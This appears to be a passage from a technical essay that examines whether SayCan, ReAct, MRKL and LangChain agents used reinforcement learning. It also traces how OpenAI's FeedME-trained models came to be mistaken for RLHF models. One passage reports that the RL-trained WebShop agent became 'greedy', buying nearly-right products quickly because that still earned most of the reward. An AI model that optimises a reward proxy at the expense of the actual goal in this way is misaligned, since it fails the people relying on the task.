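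In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been developed, SayCan planned 84% of the instructions correctly and the robot carried out 74%. In the real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning was almost as good there, but the physical skills were less reliable, and the robot completed about 74% of its correct plans, compared with about 88% in the mock kitchen. The team attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances.

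The language model was essential. When the team removed it and gave the whole instruction directly to the policies that control the arm, the robot completed none of the tasks. Those policies had learned a fixed set of short commands and could not handle other wording. Matching each instruction to the most similar known command raised the overall success rate to 9%, but only requests that needed a single skill succeeded.

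The team also removed the affordances, so the robot did whatever the language model rated highest. The share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest on the 11 "embodiment" tasks, from 64% (seven correct plans) to 18% (two). These tasks start the robot in different situations. It might be asked to put a can on the far counter when it is across the room, or when it is already at that counter holding the can. The request is the same in both cases, so the language model can't tell them apart.

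The 17 points can't be attributed to RL alone, because the test removed all the affordances together: the RL values, the distance formula, and the constants for putting things down and for stopping. If the robot is already at the far counter holding the can, the right first step is "put down the coke can", but the examples in the prompt would lead the language model to start with "find a coke can". The rule against repeating finished skills prevents this mistake. The distance formula doesn't, because it gives nearby objects an affordance close to 1. Because the team implemented the rule as a cap on the affordances, at least part of the improvement on such tasks probably came from this handwritten rule, though the RL value may help to detect that the robot has already picked something up.

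The constant of 0.1 for "done" also influenced what the robot did. In one recorded run, someone asked for two sodas, and the language model's scores favored stopping after the robot delivered the first. According to the paper, the affordances prevented this. The low constant made stopping less likely, although no part of the system had learned that it was too early to stop.

The team doesn't report a test that measures what RL contributed. Such a test would have had to replace only the pick values, perhaps with a constant or an object detector.

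### FLAN in April, PaLM in August

SayCan's success rate also appears as 70% for planning and 61% for execution. Those figures come from the first version of the paper, in April 2022, which used FLAN, a Google language model with 137 billion weights. FLAN was instruction-tuned, but with supervised learning, so it hadn't been through RL either. The second version added the results with PaLM. Ahn and colleagues presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning that December, and the web page for the submission still gives the older figures.

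*Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics*, a 2022 forum post, quotes the project's August 16 announcement, which states that switching from FLAN to PaLM halved errors. Planning failures fell by about half, from 30% to 16%, but execution failures fell by a third, from 39% to 26%. The robot completed 87% of its correct plans with FLAN and 88% with PaLM, which suggests that better planning accounts for almost all of the improvement.

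Comparing the two versions shows how much each language model depended on the affordances. The last row of the table below gives results for another method without affordances, in which the model writes a plan freely and software replaces each step with the most similar skill.

| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | FLAN | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, correct plans | 70% | 84% |
| SayCan, carried out | 61% | 74% |
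| No affordances, model chooses from the list | 38% | 67% |
| No affordances, model writes freely | 43% | 74% |

When the model chose from the list, affordances raised planning success by 32 percentage points with FLAN and 17 with PaLM, removing about half of the planning errors in each case. PaLM with affordances beat PaLM writing freely by only ten points, or about ten instructions, so luck could account for some of the difference. PaLM without affordances did slightly better than FLAN with them, so changing the language model made about as much difference to planning as adding the "Can" half of the system.

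The language model's size alone did not explain these figures. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights planned 72% of the instructions by free writing, nearly as many as the largest version and far more than FLAN, which has more than twice as many weights. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion weights, planned 38%.

The results for one group of instructions hint at what RL contributed. Instructions such as "pick up the apple and move it to the trash" spell out most of the steps but omit finding the apple first. FLAN planned all 15 of these correctly with affordances, but only three without them when choosing from the list. Without affordances, it probably followed the order of the words and tried to pick up the apple immediately, the kind of mistake that a low pick value prevents. If so, the RL network was useful in the April version. It may have mattered less for these instructions by August,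 when PaLM planned all 15 correctly by free writing without affordances.

### A version without the RL network

In August 2022 the team also released a small version of SayCan that anyone could run. It replaces the kitchen with a simulated table, where a robot arm moves colored blocks into bowls, onto other blocks or to set places on the table. The selection rule is the same, but GPT-3 scores the skills and a policy trained by imitation moves the arm. That policy had no value function, so the team used an object detector for the affordances. A skill such as putting the green block in the red bowl counts as possible if the detector finds both objects on the table.

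This version of the program has little to do with reward. In a copy posted under the title *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, the simulated environment includes a function for computing reward, as such environments usually do, but the function always returns 0. Beside it is a note to check someday whether the robot followed its instructions.

SayCan's method does not require RL. Its rule uses an estimate of whether a skill will succeed, and an object detector can provide one if the setting is simple enough. The kitchen robot might not have done as well with a detector, though. On the simulated table, knowing that a block is present is nearly enough to know that the arm can move it. In a kitchen, an object may be visible but too far away, behind something else or at an awkward angle, and a value function trained on many attempts can account for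 these difficulties.

It is less clear whether the tabletop version is entirely free of RL. The program calls text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, and labels it "InstructGPT", a name that OpenAI also used for models trained with RLHF. The answer depends on how OpenAI trained that model.

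## ReAct and MRKL: frozen weights with written or learned prompts

Yao and colleagues ran most of their ReAct experiments on PaLM-540B, the model behind SayCan's August results, and also left its weights unchanged. The model did more in ReAct than in SayCan, where it scored a fixed list of skills and received no feedback on their results. In ReAct it wrote its own actions, and the software added the result of each action to the model's input before the model wrote the next one.

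### Thoughts as actions

That text is the context $c_t$, and the model's next output follows the policy $\pi(a_t\mid c_t)$. WebGPT's software replaced the context with a fresh summary at every step. ReAct's context only grows:

$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The only limit is the length of input that the model can take.

Yao and colleagues then enlarged the set of things the model may do. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions that the environment accepts, the model chooses from

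$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all pieces of language. An output from $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought". The environment doesn't react to it, so no observation follows, and the new context is just the old one with the thought at the end. Because the weights are frozen, a thought can affect later actions only by being there when the model computes their probabilities. If the model has written that lamps are usually on desks, "go to desk 1" becomes more probable than it was before.

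A policy over all of language would be very hard to learn from scratch, so Yao and colleagues used a model that could already write plausible sentences and showed it what to do with a few worked examples. For questions about facts, they gave it three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. "Lookup" finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. They deliberately made these tools weaker than the best search software of the time, so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

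In one worked example, the question is the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The search returns a description of mountain building in Colorado that doesn't mention an eastern sector. A lookup of "eastern sector" shows that it extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions, so the next search specifies the one in the United States. That page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the last action submits those figures.

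A person wrote all of that trace except the observations. For each new question, the model receives several such traces, then the question, and continues the pattern. The software runs each action as the model produces it and pastes in the real result. In question answering, a thought comes before every action. In longer tasks such as games, the examples contain only occasional thoughts, and the model determines when to write one.

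This arrangement also lets a person change the system's behavior in the middle of a task. In one game, a run failed because the model had written something false about its situation. When Yao and colleagues deleted the false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, the same model succeeded. They point out that a person can't change an RL policy this way, because they can't usefully edit its weights by hand.

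### Questions answered from Wikipedia

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, whose questions each require at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where the system must determine whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. They put six worked examples in the prompt for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and found that more examples didn't help. They built the comparison prompts from the same examples, removing the thoughts to make the "Act" prompt and the actions to make the chain-of-thought prompt.

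| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5% | 89.5% |

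On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse when it looked things up than when it answered from memory, and supervised systems built for the task scored more than twice as high. On FEVER, where a small detail can make a true claim false, ReAct did better than answering from memory. Combining lookup and memory gave the best results. One combination used ReAct first and, if it had no answer after a set number of steps, switched to a majority vote over several answers from memory. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the votes. Neither combination uses a reward signal, because the vote only counts answers and doesn't score them.

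To find out why the methods failed, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, split evenly between ReAct and chain of thought and between right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. This is roughly what one would expect, since PaLM's training included text about looking things up but no practice at searching and no correction of bad searches.

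### ALFWorld and the best of six prompts

ReAct's larger gains came in two environments that require long series of actions. One of them, ALFWorld, is a text game set in a simulated household. The player types commands such as "take paper 2" to complete one of six types of task, for example heating food or examining an object under a lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert policy may need more than 50 steps.

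For each type of task, Yao and colleagues wrote out three example games with thoughts. Each prompt contained two of the three, in either order, which gave six possible prompts per type. They tested each of the six prompt sets on 134 games that were not in the training set. ReAct completed 57% of the games on average, 48% with the worst set and 71% with the best. The best set without thoughts completed 45%. Their main baseline, an imitation agent called BUTLER, completed 37% after training on 100,000 expert games for each type of task.

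The usually quoted figure for ReAct is 71%, 34 points above BUTLER. That is the result for the best of six prompt sets, which can only be identified by running all six and counting the successes. Because those counts determine which prompt set the system uses, the 71% system does not meet the strictest reading of "no reinforcement learning". The amount of feedback is very small, at most about 2.6 bits for a choice among six, but the chosen set scored 14 points above the average. The 57% average involves no such choice and still beats BUTLER by 20 points, even though BUTLER's 37% is itself the best of eight runs.

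Selection had a bigger effect on the comparison between ReAct and Act. Yao and colleagues also list the best result on each type of task. Act's six best results average 64%, far above the 45% total for its best single prompt set, so they must come from more than one set. ReAct's six average 75%. If a builder could pick a separate prompt for each type of task, the advantage of writing thoughts would shrink from 26 points to about 11. Act's results seem to depend heavily on which examples it gets.

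A footnote in the ReAct paper also mentions that other researchers had built a much stronger imitation agent than BUTLER by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues left that agent out of the comparison because it had trained on all six types of task together, while BUTLER and ReAct handled each type separately. ReAct's result therefore shows that a very large model given two examples can beat one particular agent, a small model trained on 100,000 examples, but not how prompting compares with imitation when both start from a good language model.

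### What "outperforms reinforcement learning" meant

According to the ReAct abstract, the method beats "imitation and reinforcement learning methods" by 34 and 10 percentage points "respectively". The two numbers correspond to the two test environments, not to imitation and RL. The 34-point lead is on ALFWorld, where the baseline was BUTLER and involved no RL. The 10-point lead is on WebShop, a simulated online store and the only one of the two environments with an RL comparison.

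Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built the store from 1.18 million Amazon products. Shunyu Yao is the first author of both papers. The agent receives a request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and has to search, open product pages, choose options such as size and color, and buy something. A program then computes the reward:

$$r=r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{attributes matched}+\text{options matched}+\text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested}+\text{options requested}+1}.$$

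The price term is 1 or 0, and $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the product is the wrong type. Suppose the request lists two attributes and one color. An agent that buys a product of the right type with both attributes, at an acceptable price but in the wrong color, earns 3/4. The "score" is the average reward times 100, while the success rate counts only purchases that earn the full reward of 1.

| Agent | Score | Success rate |
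|---|---|---|
| Search for the whole request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then RL | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| PaLM-540B with an Act prompt | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| PaLM-540B with a ReAct prompt | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The imitation agent combined two language models that predate GPT-3. BART wrote the search queries, and BERT chose which button to click on all other pages. Yao, Chen and colleagues trained both on 1,012 recorded shopping trips, which supplied 1,421 queries and 9,558 clicks. BERT scored each available button against the page, and the agent sampled one based on those scores. This version of BERT has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, so PaLM-540B is roughly 5,000 times as large.

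For the RL version, WebShop continued training BERT in the store on 10,587 requests, using a method much like REINFORCE with a learned value function as the baseline. It kept BART frozen because earlier research had suggested that RL can degrade the language of a model that generates text. BART supplied its ten most likely queries, and BERT learned to pick one. So RL changed the weights of one language model, BERT, but not those of BART, which wrote the queries.

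RL raised the score by 2.5 points and lowered the success rate slightly. The average shopping trip fell from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent looked at fewer products and made fewer searches. It got better at matching attributes, type and price but worse at choosing options, where its score fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Yao, Chen and colleagues say the agent became more "greedy". This is unsurprising, because RL optimized the reward rather than the success rate, and a quick purchase of nearly the right product still earns most of the reward.

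RL had made hardly any difference to the imitation agent's performance, so ReAct's lead over the RL agent was almost the same as its lead over the imitation agent, 11.3 points against 10.9. We can learn little about RL as a method from this comparison, because nobody trained PaLM by RL on WebShop or tried ReAct prompts on BERT. Yao and colleagues compared a huge frozen model that had seen one example with a small model that had trained on thousands of clicks and then trained further by RL.

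A larger language model should do well in this store because the task depends on recognizing that a customer's phrase and a seller's messy description mean the same thing. Yao, Chen and colleagues tested a program that had access to the hidden reward, tried every product and option in the search results, and bought the best. Even when searching with only the customer's own words, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, so the hard part was finding the right product among the results. When they started BERT from random weights instead of its pretrained ones, the imitation agent's success rate fell by nearly two thirds.

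Size alone doesn't explain ReAct's result, however. PaLM with an Act prompt did about as well as the two trained agents, and adding thoughts raised its success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. RL had made the small agent worse at choosing product options. In the ReAct runs that Yao and colleagues examined, the thoughts often connected a request to those options. One example was that a bench of a certain size would count as space-saving.

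### Fine-tuning on correct runs

Some versions of ReAct did change the model's weights. Writing thoughts and actions by hand is slow, so Yao and colleagues used the prompted system to produce training data. They collected 3,000 HotpotQA runs that ended in a correct answer. They then fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, to reproduce the complete runs, including thoughts, actions and observations. They did the same with the other prompting methods.

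Before this training, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on both smaller models, apparently because they couldn't learn to reason and act together from a handful of examples. Afterwards it was the best. The fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method on the 540B model. Yao and colleagues trained the ReAct versions for 4,000 steps of 64 runs each, or about 85 passes through the data, and found that more training generally helped. Models trained on bare answers or on reasoning without actions soon got worse. The researchers' explanation is that those models were memorizing facts, some of them invented, while the ReAct and Act models were learning to look facts up.

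This experiment uses the ordinary behavior cloning loss, but the model copies only successful runs, and those come from another model instead of a person. This is filtered imitation, like SayCan's use of the robots' own attempts, and it fails the strictest reading much more clearly than the choice among six prompts does. Yao and colleagues also named RL as a promising addition to ReAct for future work, which suggests they had no objection to it in principle and had not yet tried it.

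### How much depends on the examples

If nobody trained PaLM to play ALFWorld, its skill had to come from pretraining and from the two example games in the prompt. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested which features of the prompt matter by running the original ReAct code with four newer models and changing only the examples. The figures are success rates on ALFWorld.

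| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| One of the two from another type of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

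In the bottom row, where neither example matched the task, no model succeeded more than 6.6% of the time, although all six types of task take place in the same kind of house and use mostly the same commands. Even with examples of a closely related task, putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate at putting two objects somewhere fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate a similar example, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success.

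Their evidence for the first part of that conclusion is strong. It also fits the way Yao and colleagues set up the game, with separate examples for each type of task, as the team that built ALFWorld had done. The evidence on thoughts is more mixed. Replacing them with a stock phrase hardly hurt the GPT models and even helped GPT-4, but it cut Claude's successes by almost half. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games each, so a difference of ten points between two of their results could be chance, though Claude's drop is too large for that. Yao and colleagues measured the value of thoughts with PaLM by removing them altogether, which none of these prompts does.

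The newer models also did rather badly with the original prompt. Three of the four scored below PaLM's average of 57%, and GPT-4 scored lowest. The prompt or the game evidently suited them less well than it had suited PaLM, so we should be careful about using these results to draw conclusions about the 2022 system.

The sensitivity to examples matters more to the question of training than the dispute about reasoning does. A ReAct prompt contains the same kind of demonstrations that behavior cloning uses, but it has two instead of thousands, and they don't change the weights. ReAct used no RL or other training, but people still had to show the system how to perform each type of task.

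### MRKL's learned prompt

AI21 Labs' own MRKL system kept its language model frozen and used a prompt learned by a training algorithm, not written by a person. MRKL is often described, like ReAct, as a frozen language model with a clever prompt, which leaves out how the prompt was made.

Karpas and colleagues call MRKL's modules experts, and the part that chooses among them the router. If no expert fits, the router sends the input to a general language model. Their implementation, Jurassic-X, included a calculator. A calculator can't process "I had twelve balls and lost one", so Jurassic-X first used J1-large, a language model with 7 billion weights, to extract the arguments 12, minus and 1. Because the calculator did the arithmetic, every wrong answer in the experiments was an extraction error.

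To teach the model this task, they used prompt tuning, a method from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, by looking it up in a table that is part of the model's weights. Someone who writes a prompt can in effect choose only vectors from this table. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of the input and lets their numbers take any value.

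Training starts from a question $X$ and the correct output $Y$. The software places the extra vectors $V$ in front of the vectors for $X$, runs the frozen network, and computes the loss $-\ln P_\theta(Y\mid V,X)$. It then works backward through the network to find how a small change in each number of $V$ would affect that loss. In its simplest form the update is

$$V\leftarrow V+\eta\,\nabla_V \ln P_\theta(Y\mid V,X),$$

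where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The weights $\theta$ take part in the calculation but stay the same. After many examples, $V$ has become a prompt that makes correct outputs probable, though it needn't correspond to any words. Lester and colleagues looked for the tokens nearest to their learned vectors and, apart from the names of the possible answers, found little that they could interpret.

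Prompt tuning changes very few numbers. Five vectors contain 20,480 numbers in the largest model Lester and colleagues tested, which has 11 billion weights. Karpas and colleagues used ten vectors, which at the same length would contain about 41,000 numbers, while the model's 7 billion weights stayed fixed. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning did as well on a set of eight language tasks as retraining the whole 11-billion-weight model, but did worse than retraining with smaller models.

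In their first experiment, Karpas and colleagues trained the vectors on just 40 sums of two single-digit numbers. Training ran for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each, so each sum was used about 2,400 times. They then tested the model on the other single-digit sums and on 50 problems of each greater length, up to nine digits. It passed the right arguments to the calculator every time. With multiplication it made one mistake, on a six-digit problem. GPT-3, working without a calculator, had solved about 26% of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones.

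Copying nine-digit numbers into a calculator is much easier than adding them, so the comparison with GPT-3 mainly shows the value of having a calculator. It is also weak evidence for prompt tuning, because Karpas and colleagues report in an appendix that J1-large with ten ordinary written examples also generalized perfectly to nine-digit numbers. The learned vectors became useful when the wording of the questions varied.

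| Test on addition | Ten learned vectors | Ten written examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit numbers, in digits | 100% | 100% |
| Five-digit numbers, in words | 99% | 60% |
| Nine-digit numbers, in words | 98% | 0% |
| "The sum of x and y is", after training on "How much is x plus y?" | 99.3% | 22% |

For the two rows with number words, the training examples had also used words. When Karpas and colleagues trained the vectors only on digits and tested them on words, accuracy fell to 15.6%. When they trained on words and tested on digits, it was 98.7%. Training on digits teaches the model to copy them but not to convert words such as "twenty seven" to numbers. After training on single operations, the system also failed on some combinations, correctly answering only 1% of questions such as "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8".

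Jurassic-X's calculator module shows that a language model can stay frozen while the system around it learns by gradient descent. This learning was supervised, not RL. The strictest reading of "no RL" is hard to apply here, because in the later experiments the team tested checkpoints from several stages of training on a separate set of problems and kept the best one. This selection depended on scoring outputs, as did the choice of when to stop training WebGPT's behavior-cloned model, which reward model scores helped decide. But almost everyone who trains a model by supervised learning selects checkpoints this way, so a reading that counts the selection as a reward signal would exclude most supervised learning too.

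These experiments cover only the extraction of arguments. Karpas and colleagues describe the router as a specialized neural network that builders have to retrain when they add a module, but they leave how it learns to choose between modules for a separate discussion. The paper therefore doesn't establish how Jurassic-X came to send a question to the calculator, although choosing a module is arguably more agent-like than extracting arguments.

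### LangChain's agents

The idea that MRKL was a prompting method probably comes in large part from LangChain, an open-source library that Harrison Chase started in October 2022. The library gave developers ready-made methods for connecting language models to search engines and other tools, and two of these methods were named ReAct and MRKL.

The page for LangChain's first release, *Building applications with LLMs through composability*, offered example prompts for OpenAI's models, including one for search and one for arithmetic, but nothing called ReAct or MRKL. Chase added ReAct on October 26, about three weeks after the date of the ReAct paper (LangChain repository, 2022). The code reused the paper's demonstrations as well as its method, and the examples in its prompt begin with the same question about the Colorado orogeny as the paper's.

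LangChain has a source file labelled as an "attempt to implement" the MRKL systems in the paper by Karpas and colleagues. The file imports a prompt template and a general-purpose language model, and a later version assembles its prompt from fixed text and descriptions of the available tools. The opening of the prompt, quoted in LangChain's documentation for the agent, tells the model to answer questions as best it can and introduces a list of tools. In a copy of the full text from a later release, hosted at Supermodel Tools, the opening is followed by a format consisting of a question, a thought, an action, the action's input and an observation, repeated as needed until the final answer.

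That format comes from ReAct. LangChain's MRKL agent took the idea of choosing among tools from the MRKL paper, but it had no trained router or learned vectors. Its prompt contains no worked examples, so the model has to infer what to do from the format and the tool descriptions. This is harder than what Yao and colleagues asked PaLM to do. Such a prompt suits a model that has already had a good deal of training in following instructions.

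By late November, LangChain was calling such programs agents. Its ReAct notebook, in lines dated November 22, introduces "an agent to implement the ReAct logic". The LangChain README (2022), from the same month, defines an agent as an "LLM-powered class" that determines which tools to use and in what order. It contrasts this with a chain, where the developer fixes the order in advance. The definition covers only what the program does and doesn't specify how the model inside it was trained.

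LangChain didn't train any model for these agents. Unless a developer specified something else, they ran on whatever OpenAI model the library used by default, and the default changed:

| Date | LangChain's default OpenAI model |
|---|---|
| Until November 28, 2022 | text-davinci-002 |
| From November 28, 2022 | text-davinci-003 |
| From December 18, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |

The first entry comes from an early, undated version of LangChain's code for calling OpenAI, and the second comes from a change recorded in the repository. According to LangChain (2023), Chase's team made the last change because OpenAI was about to shut down the older models.

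LangChain's change of default model didn't affect the ReAct example, because the published notebook specifies text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model that Yao and colleagues had tried alongside PaLM. But a developer who had built an MRKL agent without specifying a model, and who updated the library at the end of November, got text-davinci-003 under exactly the same prompt, and OpenAI had trained the two models differently.

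## What had been done to the OpenAI models beneath the prompts

Someone who builds an agent from a prompt and a frozen model controls only part of the resulting policy. In $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t)$, the builder writes the start of the context $c_t$, but the weights $\theta$ are the result of all the training the model's company did.

Even a very short prompt can bring out these effects. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models on 21 language datasets. One of them, davinci, is the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. It did well on several datasets when the prompt ended with "Answer". When Ye and colleagues deleted that word, the share of outputs they could interpret as answers fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried. A base model continues a text, and an instruction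 alone has many plausible continuations besides a reply.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI's remedy was to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three stages of training that produced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments.

The first stage was behavior cloning. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples. As with WebGPT, the team kept training after the model's predictions on held-out demonstrations had stopped improving, and used a reward model's scores to choose the final version.

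For the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking $K$ outputs gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so nine outputs give 36. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons. It had 6 billion weights, even when the model whose outputs it scored had 175 billion, because larger reward models were sometimes unstable in training.

PPO came last, on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. In each episode the model received one prompt and wrote one response, and the reward model scored it. The quantity to maximize was

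$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\!\left[\ln\pi(x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first stage. The first part is the familiar reward with a penalty for drifting. In the second part, $x$ is ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

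Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples, the best that two of the researchers could find in an hour each. An InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion weights also beat the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT beat the model from the first stage 73% of the time, which better shows what RL added. In WebGPT, RL had beaten cloning only 58% of the time.

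This RL was general and did not train the models to act. Contractors classed about 46% of the prompts as requests to write something, 12% as open questions and 11% as requests for ideas. They had no category for searching or using tools, and every episode ended after a single response. An agent built on such a model would therefore use a language model that had been trained with RL, but not on the acting task.

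### Three methods under one name

Developers' software sent text to OpenAI's models and received their output through the company's API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's announcement of January 27, 2022, said that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. It called RLHF the company's "core technique" and described the three stages. But a footnote said that the models on the API used a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI said it would describe in a later publication.

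That method was FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"). Ye and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, describe it as supervised training on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The new model learned to reproduce these texts. OpenAI left out all lower-rated outputs, so a response rated 6 had no more influence on this final training than one rated 1. The training also used no reward model.

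FeedME is filtered imitation, like ReAct's fine-tuning on correct runs, so a model trained this way does not meet the strictest definition of "no reinforcement learning". But FeedME is not RLHF, because it uses no RL algorithm.

Between 2020 and the end of 2022, OpenAI's largest models for text and code came out of several different procedures.

| Model | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|
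| davinci | (GPT-3 itself) | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | None; a base model for text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | The same family as text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |

OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, and Ouyang and colleagues say that such early versions learned only from demonstrations. The name "InstructGPT" therefore covered three training methods: demonstrations alone in the early models, PPO in the research paper, and FeedME in the models that became the API's default.

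The name "GPT-3" was also imprecise. Text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, not on the GPT-3 of 2020. Code-davinci-002 had been trained on natural language and billions of lines of public source code. OpenAI later called this family GPT-3.5, but developers didn't know that name for most of 2022.

### How RLHF got the blame

Many people assumed that the models on the API were the ones in the InstructGPT paper. Scale (2022), which had recruited some of the InstructGPT contractors, told readers that InstructGPT models were the API's default and referred them to OpenAI's announcement and the paper for how those models were developed. Those sources describe PPO in detail, but one sentence in the announcement's footnotes suggests that the description might not apply to the API models.

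The mistake also affected research. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted on November 8, 2022, a researcher who writes as janus attributed odd behavior in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. The original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus had done the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

"Mode collapse" here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs when many others would be reasonable. Text-davinci-002 gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", often with a probability above 99% for the next token, while davinci's answers varied widely. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Other wordings changed which number text-davinci-002 gave the highest probability, and that probability ranged from about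 10% to 70%.

In another test, janus altered an answer partway through and let text-davinci-002 continue. The model adjusted to the change for a sentence or so, then often returned to the ending it would have written anyway, once word for word. Raising the sampling temperature didn't make its answers as varied as davinci's. They stayed much the same at a moderate temperature and turned into nonsense at a high one.

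It was reasonable to suspect RLHF, because pretraining teaches a model to give each continuation roughly the probability with which it occurs, whereas RL shifts probability toward whatever earns the most reward. The endings that kept returning also made janus suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on the outcomes of whole texts, not just on one token at a time.

Later that month janus retracted the explanation. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus wrote that "multiple credible sources" had provided evidence that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's behavior with dozens of people for months, and none had objected to the premise. In the correction, janus apologized for contributing to a "misinformation cascade" and quoted OpenAI's footnote from January, which janus had discovered only that day.

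OpenAI then published an index of its models for researchers, with the training method for most of them. The index seems more likely to date from late November 2022 than from October, the date some people have given. Another post had linked to janus's correction by November 23, and the correction still calls the training method a mystery. Below the correction, a reader announced that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, and gave the methods for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28. An earlier version of the index may have existed without the people most interested in the question noticing it.

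The observations in *Mysteries of mode collapse* still held after the correction, since janus had measured the model's outputs directly, but the explanation held up less well. In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared several models and found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. Some RLHF models even gave more varied outputs than base models did. A lack of variety is therefore poor evidence that a model has been through RL. The same caution applies to guessing an agent's training from how single-minded it looks. In the original post, janus had remarked that text-davinci-002, whose last stage of training was supervised, sometimes resembled "a coherent goal-directed agent" more than a base model did.

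### The dispute over OpenAI's wording

In February 2025, users of LessWrong, the forum where janus had posted the correction, argued about whether OpenAI had lied. The accuser challenged others to name anyone who had understood the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the index's release. The accuser didn't count later statements by OpenAI researchers, saying that the company had disclosed the methods by then.

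Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, and that individual researchers at the company had cleared up the confusion. But the user agreed that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct it.

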